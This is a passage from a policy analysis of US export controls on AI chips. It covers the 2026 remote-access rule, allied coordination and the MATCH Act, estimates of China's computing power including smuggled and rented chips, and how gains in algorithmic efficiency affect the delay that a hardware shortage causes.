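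Data centres that already served such customers at this scale must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Many presumably relied on BIS's earlier advice that renting out computing power was not an export. Morrison Foerster says some of BIS's current statements about the legal status of these older arrangements are contestable.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shop or social media company shows its users. BIS doesn't regard these systems as the same kind of security threat. But they can run on the same chips as a chatbot, so a data centre that relies on the exemption has to know what its customers are doing.

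The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it considers buyers there unusually likely to pass them on. Exporters don't need a licence to supply American companies' data centres in these countries if they report the shipments. BIS can add more countries, and it threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the American export control system.

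BIS called the rule a "logical extension" of the existing controls. It closes a gap that let a Chinese company rent 10,000 chips without a licence, even though it needed one to buy 1,000. But the user of a remote server is harder to identify than the buyer of a crate of chips. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories now have to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. A customer can hide its owner behind several companies, and can change what it does with the chips from one day to the next.

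### What 12,000,000 TPP allows

The threshold amounts to about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. The B200s would fill between four and five racks, a tiny part of a modern AI data centre.

A rough calculation shows how long it would take to train a very large model on this much hardware. Suppose the training run needs 10^26 operations, a figure that American officials have used to mark out the most advanced models, and that the chips work at 16 bits:

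1. Dividing 12,000,000 by 16 gives 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17.
2. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40 percent utilisation, they do 3 × 10^17 useful operations per second.
3. Dividing 10^26 by 3 × 10^17 gives about 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or ten and a half years.

Even with 8-bit arithmetic, which would make the chips twice as fast, the run would take more than five years. No company would wait that long, because the chips and the model would be out of date well before the end. So a Chinese company can't realistically train a model of this size at a single data centre that stays below the threshold.

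It can train smaller ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s. That would take about five months on 760 such chips.

A company could also rent just under 12,000,000 TPP from each of ten unrelated data centres. It would have trouble using them for one large training run, because the chips would have to exchange data over long distances, and linking the sites could make them count as one site. But it could run finished models on all of them, or use each for a separate experiment.

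### Chips, access and training compute

The calculation needed an assumption about time because TPP measures speed, while training compute is the total number of operations in a training run. That total depends on how long the chips work as well as how fast, so a limit on TPP doesn't limit training compute.

This can lead to odd results. If a customer rents 24,000,000 TPP for one week, they get about 3.6 × 10^23 useful operations, under the same assumptions as before, and the supplier may need a licence. A customer who rents half that capacity, 12,000,000 TPP, for a year gets about 26 times as many operations, but the rule requires no licence. The threshold still constrains the largest training runs, because developers want to finish within months. It does little to limit a developer who can wait longer or whose model is small.

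Controls on chips, on access and on training compute also require different information. To control chips, officials need to know what is in a shipment and who is buying it, which they can check before it leaves. To control access, they need to know who is using a data centre. The users can change daily after the chips arrive, so officials depend on the operator to identify them. To limit training compute, they would need to know how many operations went into a model. The developer's own records are the best evidence, especially if it uses several data centres or mixes rented chips with its own.

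None of the American export rules from October 2022 to November 2026 limits how many operations a developer may use to train a model. The AI Diffusion Rule came closest, because it used a threshold of 10^26 training operations to help decide which model weights would need an export licence. This would have restricted where a company could send the finished model.

Two other measures dealt with training directly, though neither capped the computing power used. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the government. The requirement rested on a defence production law, not on export controls, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In May 2025 BIS issued guidance that companies may need a licence to provide computing power for training a model of any size if they know that a Chinese customer will use the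 model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

Export law would also be an awkward basis for a general limit on training compute, because it applies mainly when goods, software or know-how go to another country or to a foreign person. An American company that trains a model in the United States, on its own chips and with American staff, exports nothing, however large the model is.

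## Can the allied approach used for quantum computers work for AI chips?

The allied approach could work for the machines that make AI chips, but it would add less to the controls on the chips themselves. The United States can already restrict sales of most advanced AI chips worldwide, because the factories that make them depend on American technology. It has less control over chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands and Japan, so it needs those two governments to take part. A handful of countries lead the chip industry and together could control its most important products, but each would put far more trade at risk than the quantum partners did.

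### What the quantum partners agreed to

Since Russia began blocking additions to the Wassenaar list, a group of countries that the law firm Covington calls "Wassenaar Minus One" has kept writing matching controls. Each country puts the same quantum entries on its own list and makes its own licensing decisions. In return, American companies can send the listed items to these countries without a licence.

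A country can join for one item at a time. In September 2024 an American company could ship both the cold chips and the amplifiers in entry 3A901 to Canada without a licence, but only the chips to Australia. Joining item by item would suit the chip industry, where different countries dominate different stages. South Korea could control exports of memory and the Netherlands could control exports of lithography machines without waiting for each other.

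*The U.S. will impose new export controls on quantum computing* (Hawkins, 2024) described the promise of easier licensing as an incentive for countries to join. That incentive can't explain why the first members joined, because Spain, France, Britain and Canada listed quantum computers before the United States offered the licensing exception. They presumably wanted the controls for their own reasons. Their companies also sold few quantum computers, so the controls cost them little in lost sales.

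### How American law reaches chips made abroad

Nvidia designs its AI chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. A chip that goes straight from Taiwan to China never crosses the American border, so an ordinary export control would not cover it. The foreign direct product rule covers such chips by extending American controls to goods made abroad with US technology.

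A foreign-made chip falls under the version of the rule for AI chips if it meets two conditions:

1. It is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or it comes from a plant whose major equipment is.
2. It is advanced enough to meet the thresholds for AI chips, or it is part of a computer that does.

Anyone exporting such a chip must then follow American rules, even if neither the seller nor the buyer is American. Whether they need a licence still depends on the destination, the user and the use.

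BIS used a version of the rule against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020 and wrote a version for AI chips in October 2022. The AI chip version at first covered only chips bound for China and certain other places. The AI Diffusion Rule extended it to every destination, and BIS kept that worldwide scope when it repealed most of that rule's other provisions in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster notes.

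The rule works because nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines and design software. If TSMC ignored it, the United States could cut off its supplies and servicing. The makers of quantum refrigerators depend much less on American technology.

But American law is harder to enforce abroad than at home. BIS can punish a foreign company by cutting it off from American goods, but it can't search a warehouse in Malaysia without the local authorities' help.

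### Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment

A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), which has a longer wavelength. The best of these, called immersion machines, print finer patterns by using a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer. A factory can make fairly advanced chips with immersion machines by exposing the same layer of a chip several times, though this is slower and wastes more chips.

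When the United States restricted chipmaking equipment in October 2022, American companies lost Chinese orders that their Dutch and Japanese competitors could still fill. American officials therefore negotiated with both governments. Japan began to control 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands restricted some DUV machines that September. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026).

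Like the quantum controls, these were written by each government into its own law. But the governments didn't adopt a shared text, and Hawkins reported that differences between the American and allied rules frustrated American companies. Senator Ricketts, a Republican, wants stricter controls, and his office says that allied companies still sell replacements for the tools that American companies may not sell (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026).

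Servicing is another point of disagreement. China has imported hundreds of Dutch immersion machines that need constant servicing from ASML, according to the *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) from the Vandenberg Coalition, an American advocacy group. A ban on servicing could gradually stop those machines, while a ban on new sales would leave them running. That makes a servicing ban more powerful, but also more damaging to relations with China.

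### Which governments have listed AI chips

The EU has listed some AI chips in the 500 series that took effect in November 2025. The British series is broadly similar. Companies in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the chips and their memory, but it is unclear how closely those countries' lists match the American thresholds.

Malaysia, which is not a US ally, introduced a narrower control in July 2025. Anyone who exports American AI chips from Malaysia, or ships them through it, must notify the government 30 days ahead and get a permit.

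European companies make few leading AI chips, but European distributors and data centres buy many. The EU control-list entry gives customs officers in Rotterdam or Hamburg grounds under EU law to stop a shipment to China. It would remain in force if the United States loosened its rules, although each member state decides which licences to grant.

### The two supply chains compared

The table shows the main suppliers at each stage.

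| Product | Stage | Main suppliers | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers | Dilution refrigerators | Bluefors, Oxford Instruments, Leiden Cryogenics, at least ten Chinese makers | Finland, UK, Netherlands, China |
| Quantum computers | Enriched silicon | a few facilities | several, including Russia and China |
| Quantum computers | Control electronics | many companies | United States, several European countries, Israel, China |
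| AI chips | Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon; Huawei | United States; China |
| AI chips | Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| AI chips | EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands |
| AI chips | Immersion lithography | ASML, Nikon | Netherlands, Japan |
| AI chips | High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

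High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that sits next to the processor and feeds it data quickly. Chinese companies also make advanced processors and are working on this memory, but they lag behind the companies in the table.

In a RUSI commentary, Huber contrasts the "deep and highly specialised" chip supply chain with the quantum one, which he calls "more shallow and dispersed" and therefore easier to innovate around. A Chinese company making refrigerators for quantum computers had to master one difficult machine, but a Chinese competitor to ASML would need to master the light source, the mirrors and the wafer stage, each of which took a specialised company decades to perfect.

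Leading AI chips have much more in common than rival types of quantum computer, which share few critical parts. Whether Nvidia, AMD or Google designs them, leading AI chips need advanced fabrication and fast memory, so a control on either would affect every designer.

Analysts don't agree on where the quantum choke points are. The Quantum Insider's summary of the IISS analysis lists control electronics both among the best targets and among the products with so many suppliers that controls only cause friction. A map by MIT CTL, a logistics research centre, includes 160 companies and critical materials.

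American quantum companies also depend on foreign suppliers, some of them in China, for materials such as enriched silicon wafers, according to CNAS (2026). China restricts exports of some equipment for cooling to very low temperatures. *The Quantum Revolution* (Freymann, 2026), a guide for policymakers in allied countries, argues that no single nation can control every layer of quantum technology.

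For AI chips, five governments would be enough to cover the leading suppliers outside China: the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Wassenaar would be an awkward place to coordinate them even without Russia's veto, because Taiwan isn't a member.

The disadvantage of concentration is that each government's decision affects a very large business. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), one proposed American law could cost ASML up to $9 billion in sales, about 28 times the higher estimate of the world market for dilution refrigerators in 2025. A government that would accept losing a few refrigerator sales may well fight to protect its largest technology company.

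### The case for a coalition

Allied lists could do three things for chips that the foreign direct product rule does badly. First, they could stop companies in one country from filling orders that another country forbids its own companies to fill. This matters most for chipmaking equipment, where ASML and Tokyo Electron compete with American companies or sell machines for other steps in the same factories.

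The second is enforcement. An allied customs service that finds a listed chip can act under its own law, without deciding whether to help Washington enforce a foreign rule. The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company headquartered in Singapore, shows how important local authorities are. The company allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies through subsidiaries in the region. It denies wrongdoing. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that Indonesian officials raided the company's local office after a request from the FBI. They found server racks without the chips, which suggests that the chips were never installed there. American officials could not have searched the office on their own.

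Finally, the United States could reward a country for controlling the re-export of chips by letting it import them without individual licences. This would be riskier than the quantum exception, because a small chip is much easier to resell than a quantum computer. The country would therefore have to check where the chips were after delivery, as well as adopt the right control-list entry.

Under this approach, each ally still makes its own licensing decisions. That makes allies easier to recruit, but it also lets one member approve exports that the others refuse. In CoCom, the Cold War group that preceded Wassenaar, members could block one another's exports of listed goods to communist countries. CoCom worked because its members broadly agreed about the Soviet Union, whereas the United States and its allies agree much less about trade with China.

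### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties in Congress want to force an agreement on equipment. In April 2026 they introduced the MATCH Act, or the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026). In its original form, the bill would work like this:

1. Within 60 days, American agencies list the equipment to control and the Chinese factories to cut off. They look for equipment that China and other "countries of concern" don't make in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. All immersion lithography machines are on the list automatically.
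2. Diplomats ask allied governments to stop selling this equipment to those countries and to stop servicing machines in the listed factories.
3. After 150 days, the agencies either certify that all the allies have done so or extend American controls to equipment from the ones that haven't. They can postpone this once, by up to 90 days.
4. If an ally adopts the controls later, the agencies may lift the American ones. They must bring them back if the ally weakens its own.

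Factories in China that foreign companies already own are exempt, and the law would expire after five years.

The bill gives American agencies authority over foreign equipment that contains any controlled American content, or that contains chips presumably made with American technology. Almost every modern machine contains such chips.

The MATCH Act threatens allies that don't adopt a list, whereas quantum partners get easier trade for adopting one. The bill also demands that allies adopt a policy of refusal, while quantum partners decide for themselves whom to supply. It would remove the disagreements over individual sales that the quantum controls allow by taking those decisions away from the allies.

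The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April 2026, according to AIP. In committee that day, a sponsor offered the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) as a replacement text. By early December lawmakers had tied the bill to the annual defence bill. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Democratic senator Ruben Gallego considered it too broad and said it might have to wait until the following year.

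### How the allies responded

The Dutch government objects most strongly to the bill's reach across borders. In June 2026 trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma seemed irritated after talks in Washington, according to NL Times. In November a foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", Stanciuc reports. The ministry holds that each country should set its own export rules.

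Sjoerdsma then told parliament he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. If it passes, his government will ask Washington not to enforce it and consider countermeasures with the EU. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, gives this account based on Bloomberg and Reuters reports. In early December Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider. EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

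These governments object to American control over their decisions, not necessarily to controls on China. The Netherlands already restricts lithography machines, and the EU adopted the quantum entries voluntarily. Huber sees the same tension in the quantum controls. He considers alignment crucial but notes that it limits Britain's freedom to set its own rules.

ASML's revenue is also at stake. Stanciuc cites a report that China provided nearly a third of it in 2025, while IO+ gives a share of about one-fifth. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that restricting sales would only make Chinese rivals build their own machines faster. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the quantum controls did help Chinese refrigerator makers find customers. His argument is weaker for lithography, because having good customers doesn't make the machine much easier to build.

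Hawkins reported in 2024 that Japan also feared Chinese retaliation if it tightened its equipment controls. China has since shown how it can put pressure on the Japanese chip industry. Chan and Yamaguchi (2026) report in *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* that in September 2026 China began to demand deposits of up to 99.2 percent on imports of a Japanese chipmaking chemical. China called this an anti-dumping measure, and it came during a dispute over Taiwan, so it wasn't a response to chip controls. But a government that joins a chip coalition has to expect similar treatment. Coalition members could make this easier to bear by agreeing in advance to support whichever country China singled out.

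### Buyers in third countries

A coalition of producers would still have to deal with countries that buy chips but don't make them. The AI Diffusion Rule angered some of them and even divided the EU by setting national limits on chip purchases for 17 members, including Poland, but not for the other ten.

The November 2026 rule singled out Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The Southeast Asian governments reacted more mildly than the Dutch. Singapore called itself a "trusted international business hub" and said it was discussing the details with American officials. Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the government was prepared for the rule and would look more closely at data centres, because it did not want Thailand to become a transit point for chips going to China. Indonesia asked its industry how the rule might affect investment. Malaysia had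 already begun to check whether companies had re-exported chips and, if so, whether they had done it legally. Brazil's position is less clear.

These countries have less bargaining power than the Netherlands, because they need American chips and don't control a machine that the United States depends on. Their cooperation may depend on how much they still gain from it. Malaysia had required export permits for more than a year when the United States imposed the new licence requirement anyway. If a country adopts controls and gets no easier access in return, its neighbours have little reason to copy it.

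### Can allies rely on American policy?

Allies also have to consider whether the United States will keep its side of a bargain. Since January 2025 it has abandoned its plan for worldwide chip limits and repeatedly changed its terms for sales to China. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the United States tightened the rules again in November 2026, on the day President Trump left for a trip that included a meeting with Xi Jinping in China.

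The quantum controls have had no comparable reversals, perhaps because nobody was losing billions in sales. Allies could write them into law without much risk that the United States would soon reverse them. An ally that gives up sales of lithography machines risks much more, because its Chinese customers may not come back even if the controls are later lifted.

Congress could make American policy steadier by putting more of it into law. The MATCH Act would do this for equipment, and Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that it would also name five restricted Chinese chip companies in the statute. But the bill does not limit American sales of finished AI chips, so the Netherlands might have to stop ASML from servicing machines in China while the United States continued to license Nvidia's H200 for Chinese customers.

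## Does limiting chips limit what AI can do?

Chip controls can hold back Chinese AI only if they reduce Chinese developers' computing power and less computing power leads to weaker AI. They have very probably reduced China's computing power, although about half of what Chinese companies use seems to come from smuggled chips or data centres abroad. The effect on AI is harder to establish, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less hardware. A chip shortage therefore delays results more than it prevents them, and current estimates imply that a tenfold shortage would delay a developer by between half a year and a little over two years.

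### How much computing power China has

To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's 8-bit arithmetic speed by the H100's, so an H20 counts as about 0.15. Like TPP, this measure leaves out memory, so it understates what the H20 can do.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count every chip that Chinese companies can use, wherever it is:

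| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | sellers' company filings |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | indictments, press reports, simulation |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | company reports |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | known data centre projects, tender documents, simulation |
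| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents is about 14 percent of the 20 million that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. ChinaTalk reports that a second analyst reached the same figure by working backwards from what China would need to train and serve its models. The two did not compare results until they had finished, but the second analyst conceded that they could both be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

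Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives lower shares because it counts different things. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 estimate, based on customs and production data, that about 10 percent of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in China, including Chinese chips, and 72 percent in the United States. By any of these counts, the United States has several times as much AI computing power as China.

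A country's total number of AI chips doesn't show how many a single developer can use. The leading developers probably use less than half of the world's AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A Chinese company that gathered a large share of China's chips could still have as many as an American competitor.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed estimate of smuggling, gives a median total of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about as much computing power as the American developer xAI had at the time.

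The researchers estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways and combined the results. The first estimate drew on indictments and press investigations, which described almost 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips, some of which may never have reached China. The researchers reduced this figure for doubtful allegations, then scaled it up for undiscovered cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, they estimated how many sellers there were in China and how many chips each one sold in a year, which gave about 700,000.

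The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumed between 10 and 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. New cases can also change the estimates a lot. When prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

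Both organisations' estimates build on an earlier CNAS estimate of about 140,000 chips in 2024, so they don't independently confirm each other. Trade records are better corroboration. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, but customs data from two countries often disagree for innocent reasons.

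Smuggled chips are also worth less to their owners than legal ones. Nvidia won't service them, and it is unclear how well other engineers can keep a large cluster running.

### Rented chips

The largest item in ChinaTalk's count, advanced chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, is also the most uncertain. Until November 2026, American rules generally allowed these rentals, so nobody had to report them. ChinaTalk's analyst added up known projects, many of them in Southeast Asia, and multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are commercially available to rent. Chinese customers could therefore be renting far more than a million, but the estimate doesn't show that they are.

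In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). These chips have a combined TPP of about 540 million, 45 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule on remote access. Chinese customers have reserved much of the capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. BIS's choice between licensing such contracts and making data centres end them will therefore affect China's computing power more than most changes to the control list have.

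Together, rented and smuggled chips make up 52 percent of ChinaTalk's total. Chips that Nvidia designed for China, the A800, H800 and H20, account for about four-fifths of the legal imports. The controls therefore reduced computing power much less than a ban on the best chips might suggest.

### Chips made in China

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, and that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also slower, so the gap in computing power is much larger. Huawei's 2026 output would be equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, the figure is no more than 6 percent.

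Huawei's main problem in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI worked out how many chips each of Huawei's sources of memory could support:

- 750,000 chips use a slower kind of memory that a Chinese company can make in large quantities;
- 430,000 use foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier;
- 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory;
- 80,000 use newly smuggled memory.

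About a third of Huawei's output depends on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the company to use up its stockpile this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much usable memory as China makes would raise that share to only about 11 percent in 2028.

ChinaTalk's figure for Chinese chips also overstates China's own manufacturing ability, because it includes chips that China could not yet have made without foreign parts. More than half of the figure comes from one model, the Ascend 910C. Engineers who took one apart found processor silicon from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

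Chinese factories can make the processors, but without the most advanced lithography machines, they fit about half as many transistors as TSMC into the same area. Epoch AI expects that to remain true until 2030. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. One of its systems closely links 384, compared with 72 in a similar Nvidia system. This works, but it takes more chips, and Huawei can't make enough of them.

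The largest known installations show the same difference. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and other evidence to estimate that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips, according to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026). These would also equal about 80,000 H100s, and would be half of the 2026 production that Epoch AI estimates for that model.

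These are forecasts, and Chinese memory makers could expand faster than expected. But the forecasts suggest that controls on lithography and memory limit China more reliably than controls on finished chips, because smuggling a server is easier than replacing a missing factory. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argues that Huawei's weakness is a reason for the United States to keep its controls and not sell China the H200.

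### Would China have more chips without the controls?

The most direct evidence that limiting chips would limit what AI can do is that smugglers' customers pay well above the manufacturer's price. Epoch AI lists one case in which servers worth about $50 million sold for $103 million, and another in which servers worth $180 million sold for $230 million. Buyers would have little reason to pay these premiums if they could buy enough chips legally.

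The controls may not explain the whole difference between China and the United States. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI, so they would probably buy fewer chips even without the controls. But the controls may be part of the reason for the low revenue, since a company that can't get enough chips can't serve as many customers.

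The Chinese government also restricted imports of the H20 after the United States allowed sales to resume in July 2025. It pushes data centres to use domestic chips, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports. Chinese data centres therefore lack some chips because of Beijing's policy, though that policy is partly a response to the American one.

### How quickly AI needs less hardware

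Developers can partly make up for missing chips by improving algorithmic efficiency, which means needing less training compute to reach a given level of capability. They do this by finding better training methods or better data.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measured how fast it improves. The researchers first combined the results of many tests into one capability score. They then compared models from the same generation of Meta's Llama series, which Meta had trained with the same methods and data but with different amounts of compute. This showed how much compute alone adds to the score. They put the rest of the improvement over time down to better methods and data. In their model,

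capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k measures the benefit of more compute and b measures the quality of the software. They found that k was about 0.168 and that b rose by 0.297 a year among the best models. The compute needed for a fixed level of capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year. It halved roughly every four and a half months.

The time it takes for software to make up for a hardware deficit is the halving time multiplied by the number of halvings needed. A tenfold deficit takes about 3.3 halvings, since 2^3.3 is about 10. The result depends heavily on the rate:

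| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute needed | Halving time | Delay from a tenfold deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older estimate (2024) | 2.8 times | 8 months | 27 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) | 6 times | 4.6 months | 15 months |
| Epoch AI's best guess (2026) | 10 times | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| MIRI | 60 times | 2 months | 7 months |

The older figure comes from a 2024 study that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) re-examines. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* bases its guess on many studies and tries to include the later stages of training, which most of those studies leave out. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looks only at the models that reached each level with the least compute so far, which resembles the situation of a developer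 trying to repeat what others have done.

None of these figures is precise. The measured rate of 6 has a range from 1 to 50. Software would never make up the deficit at a rate of 1 and would take seven months at a rate of 50. The range is this wide mainly because the three Llama generations give very different values for k. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, still found estimates that differed by a factor of ten.

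The gap between the United States and China in Epoch AI's customs estimate is about sevenfold, which would mean a delay of 13 months if efficiency improves at the measured rate of sixfold a year. The delay is shorter if the developer with fewer chips also keeps buying more. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If a developer's training compute grew at that rate while efficiency kept improving at the measured rate, it would make up a tenfold deficit in about ten months.

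Gains in training efficiency also weaken fixed thresholds. At the limit of 12,000,000 TPP for rented computing power, a training run of 10^26 operations would take ten and a half years. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 6 each year, an equally capable model would take 21 months to train after one year of progress and three and a half months after two. *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts the same problem for limits on training compute. Governments would have to keep lowering them, and eventually the compute they need to watch might fit in clusters too small to monitor.

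### Why the developer with more chips stays ahead

Efficiency gains help everyone who can use them. Suppose one country has a million chips and another has 100,000, and someone publishes a method that cuts the compute needed for every result to a sixth. The second country can now do what used to take 600,000 chips, but the first can do what used to take six million, so it still has ten times as much compute. The second country can catch up with last year's results while remaining behind the first country's current ones.

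Whether this makes chip controls worthwhile depends on their purpose. If the aim is to stay ahead, a one-year lead can last as long as the hardware gap does. If the aim is to keep a particular dangerous ability from spreading, the controls only delay it, because a model can be good enough for an attacker without being the world's best. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 per release.

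Some efficiency gains may even favour large developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older type of network it replaced. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10^15 training operations and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16. If this pattern continues at larger scales, much of the apparent progress in software depends on using more compute, and a country with few chips benefits less from it. But the experiments were tiny, and the researchers had to extrapolate by about five orders of magnitude to reach the scale of a large modern model.

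Developers also use their chips for more than training the final model. They need them for experiments, safety research and serving customers, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) stresses that these uses compete with each other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an Epoch AI finding that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. A developer that has enough chips for one big training run but few experiments has fewer chances to discover the next improvement, and has to wait for others to publish or leak theirs.

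A company needs more chips to serve customers as its product gains users. Recent models also use more computing power per answer, because they work through intermediate steps before replying. A company with an excellent model but few chips may still have to limit how many people can use the model or how long it can work on a problem.

The number of chips may matter more as AI does more of the research. Tadepalli models a developer whose AI systems carry out a growing share of its research. The number of these automated researchers depends on how many chips the developer can spare for them and how efficiently they run. In 49 percent of his simulations, AI progress kept accelerating even without additional chips or people. The model contains only one developer, but if he is right about the mechanism, a country with more chips would have more automated researchers and might improve its software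 faster too. The delays in the table above would then be too short, because they assume that both sides benefit from the same software progress.

### DeepSeek and Tencent

Critics of the controls often cite two Chinese models from 2024. Tencent released one of them, Hunyuan-Large, that November and said it had trained the model on H20s, which Nvidia could sell to China without a licence at the time. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) checked the published training code and found it consistent with recent Nvidia data centre chips, though the code alone could not show which chip Tencent had used.

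Tencent got so much out of its H20 chips by making Hunyuan-Large a mixture of experts, a network with many specialised parts of which only a few work on each piece of text. This reduces the arithmetic a large model needs. Tencent also used 16-bit numbers for much of the calculation and spread the model over many chips, which suited the H20's large memory.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that better software had made controls on hardware futile. The case doesn't support such a strong claim. They compared Hunyuan-Large mainly with other open-weight models, not with the best closed ones. They also wrote that the H20 has three-quarters of the H100's performance, but its arithmetic speed is only about 15 percent of the H100's. Tencent had a harder task than they thought, which makes its achievement more impressive but also means the control hindered it. A year later Tencent was willing to pay $1.2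 billion for access to B200s, which it probably wouldn't have done if H20s were enough.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s. R1, released in January 2025, rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the price. This was a major success for efficient software but a weaker test of chip controls. The H800 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, and the first version of the rules failed to stop it, so Nvidia sold it to China legally until October 2023.

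Switching to Chinese hardware has been harder. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Huawei chips delayed training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still ran its models mostly on Western chips. Even so, DeepSeek released strong models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts its V4 Pro about two months behind the best closed models on one widely used index when it came out in 2026. V3 had been almost ten months behind.

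### Learning from another model's answers

Chinese developers can also save compute through distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The strong model's owner has already run the experiments and training that made those answers possible.

The savings can be very large. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the language model it learned from and took 3 percent as much compute to train, according to Epoch AI. That 33-fold saving is about equal to two years of ordinary efficiency gains, if efficiency improves sixfold each year. But DistilBERT was small by today's standards, and a modern developer might not save as much.

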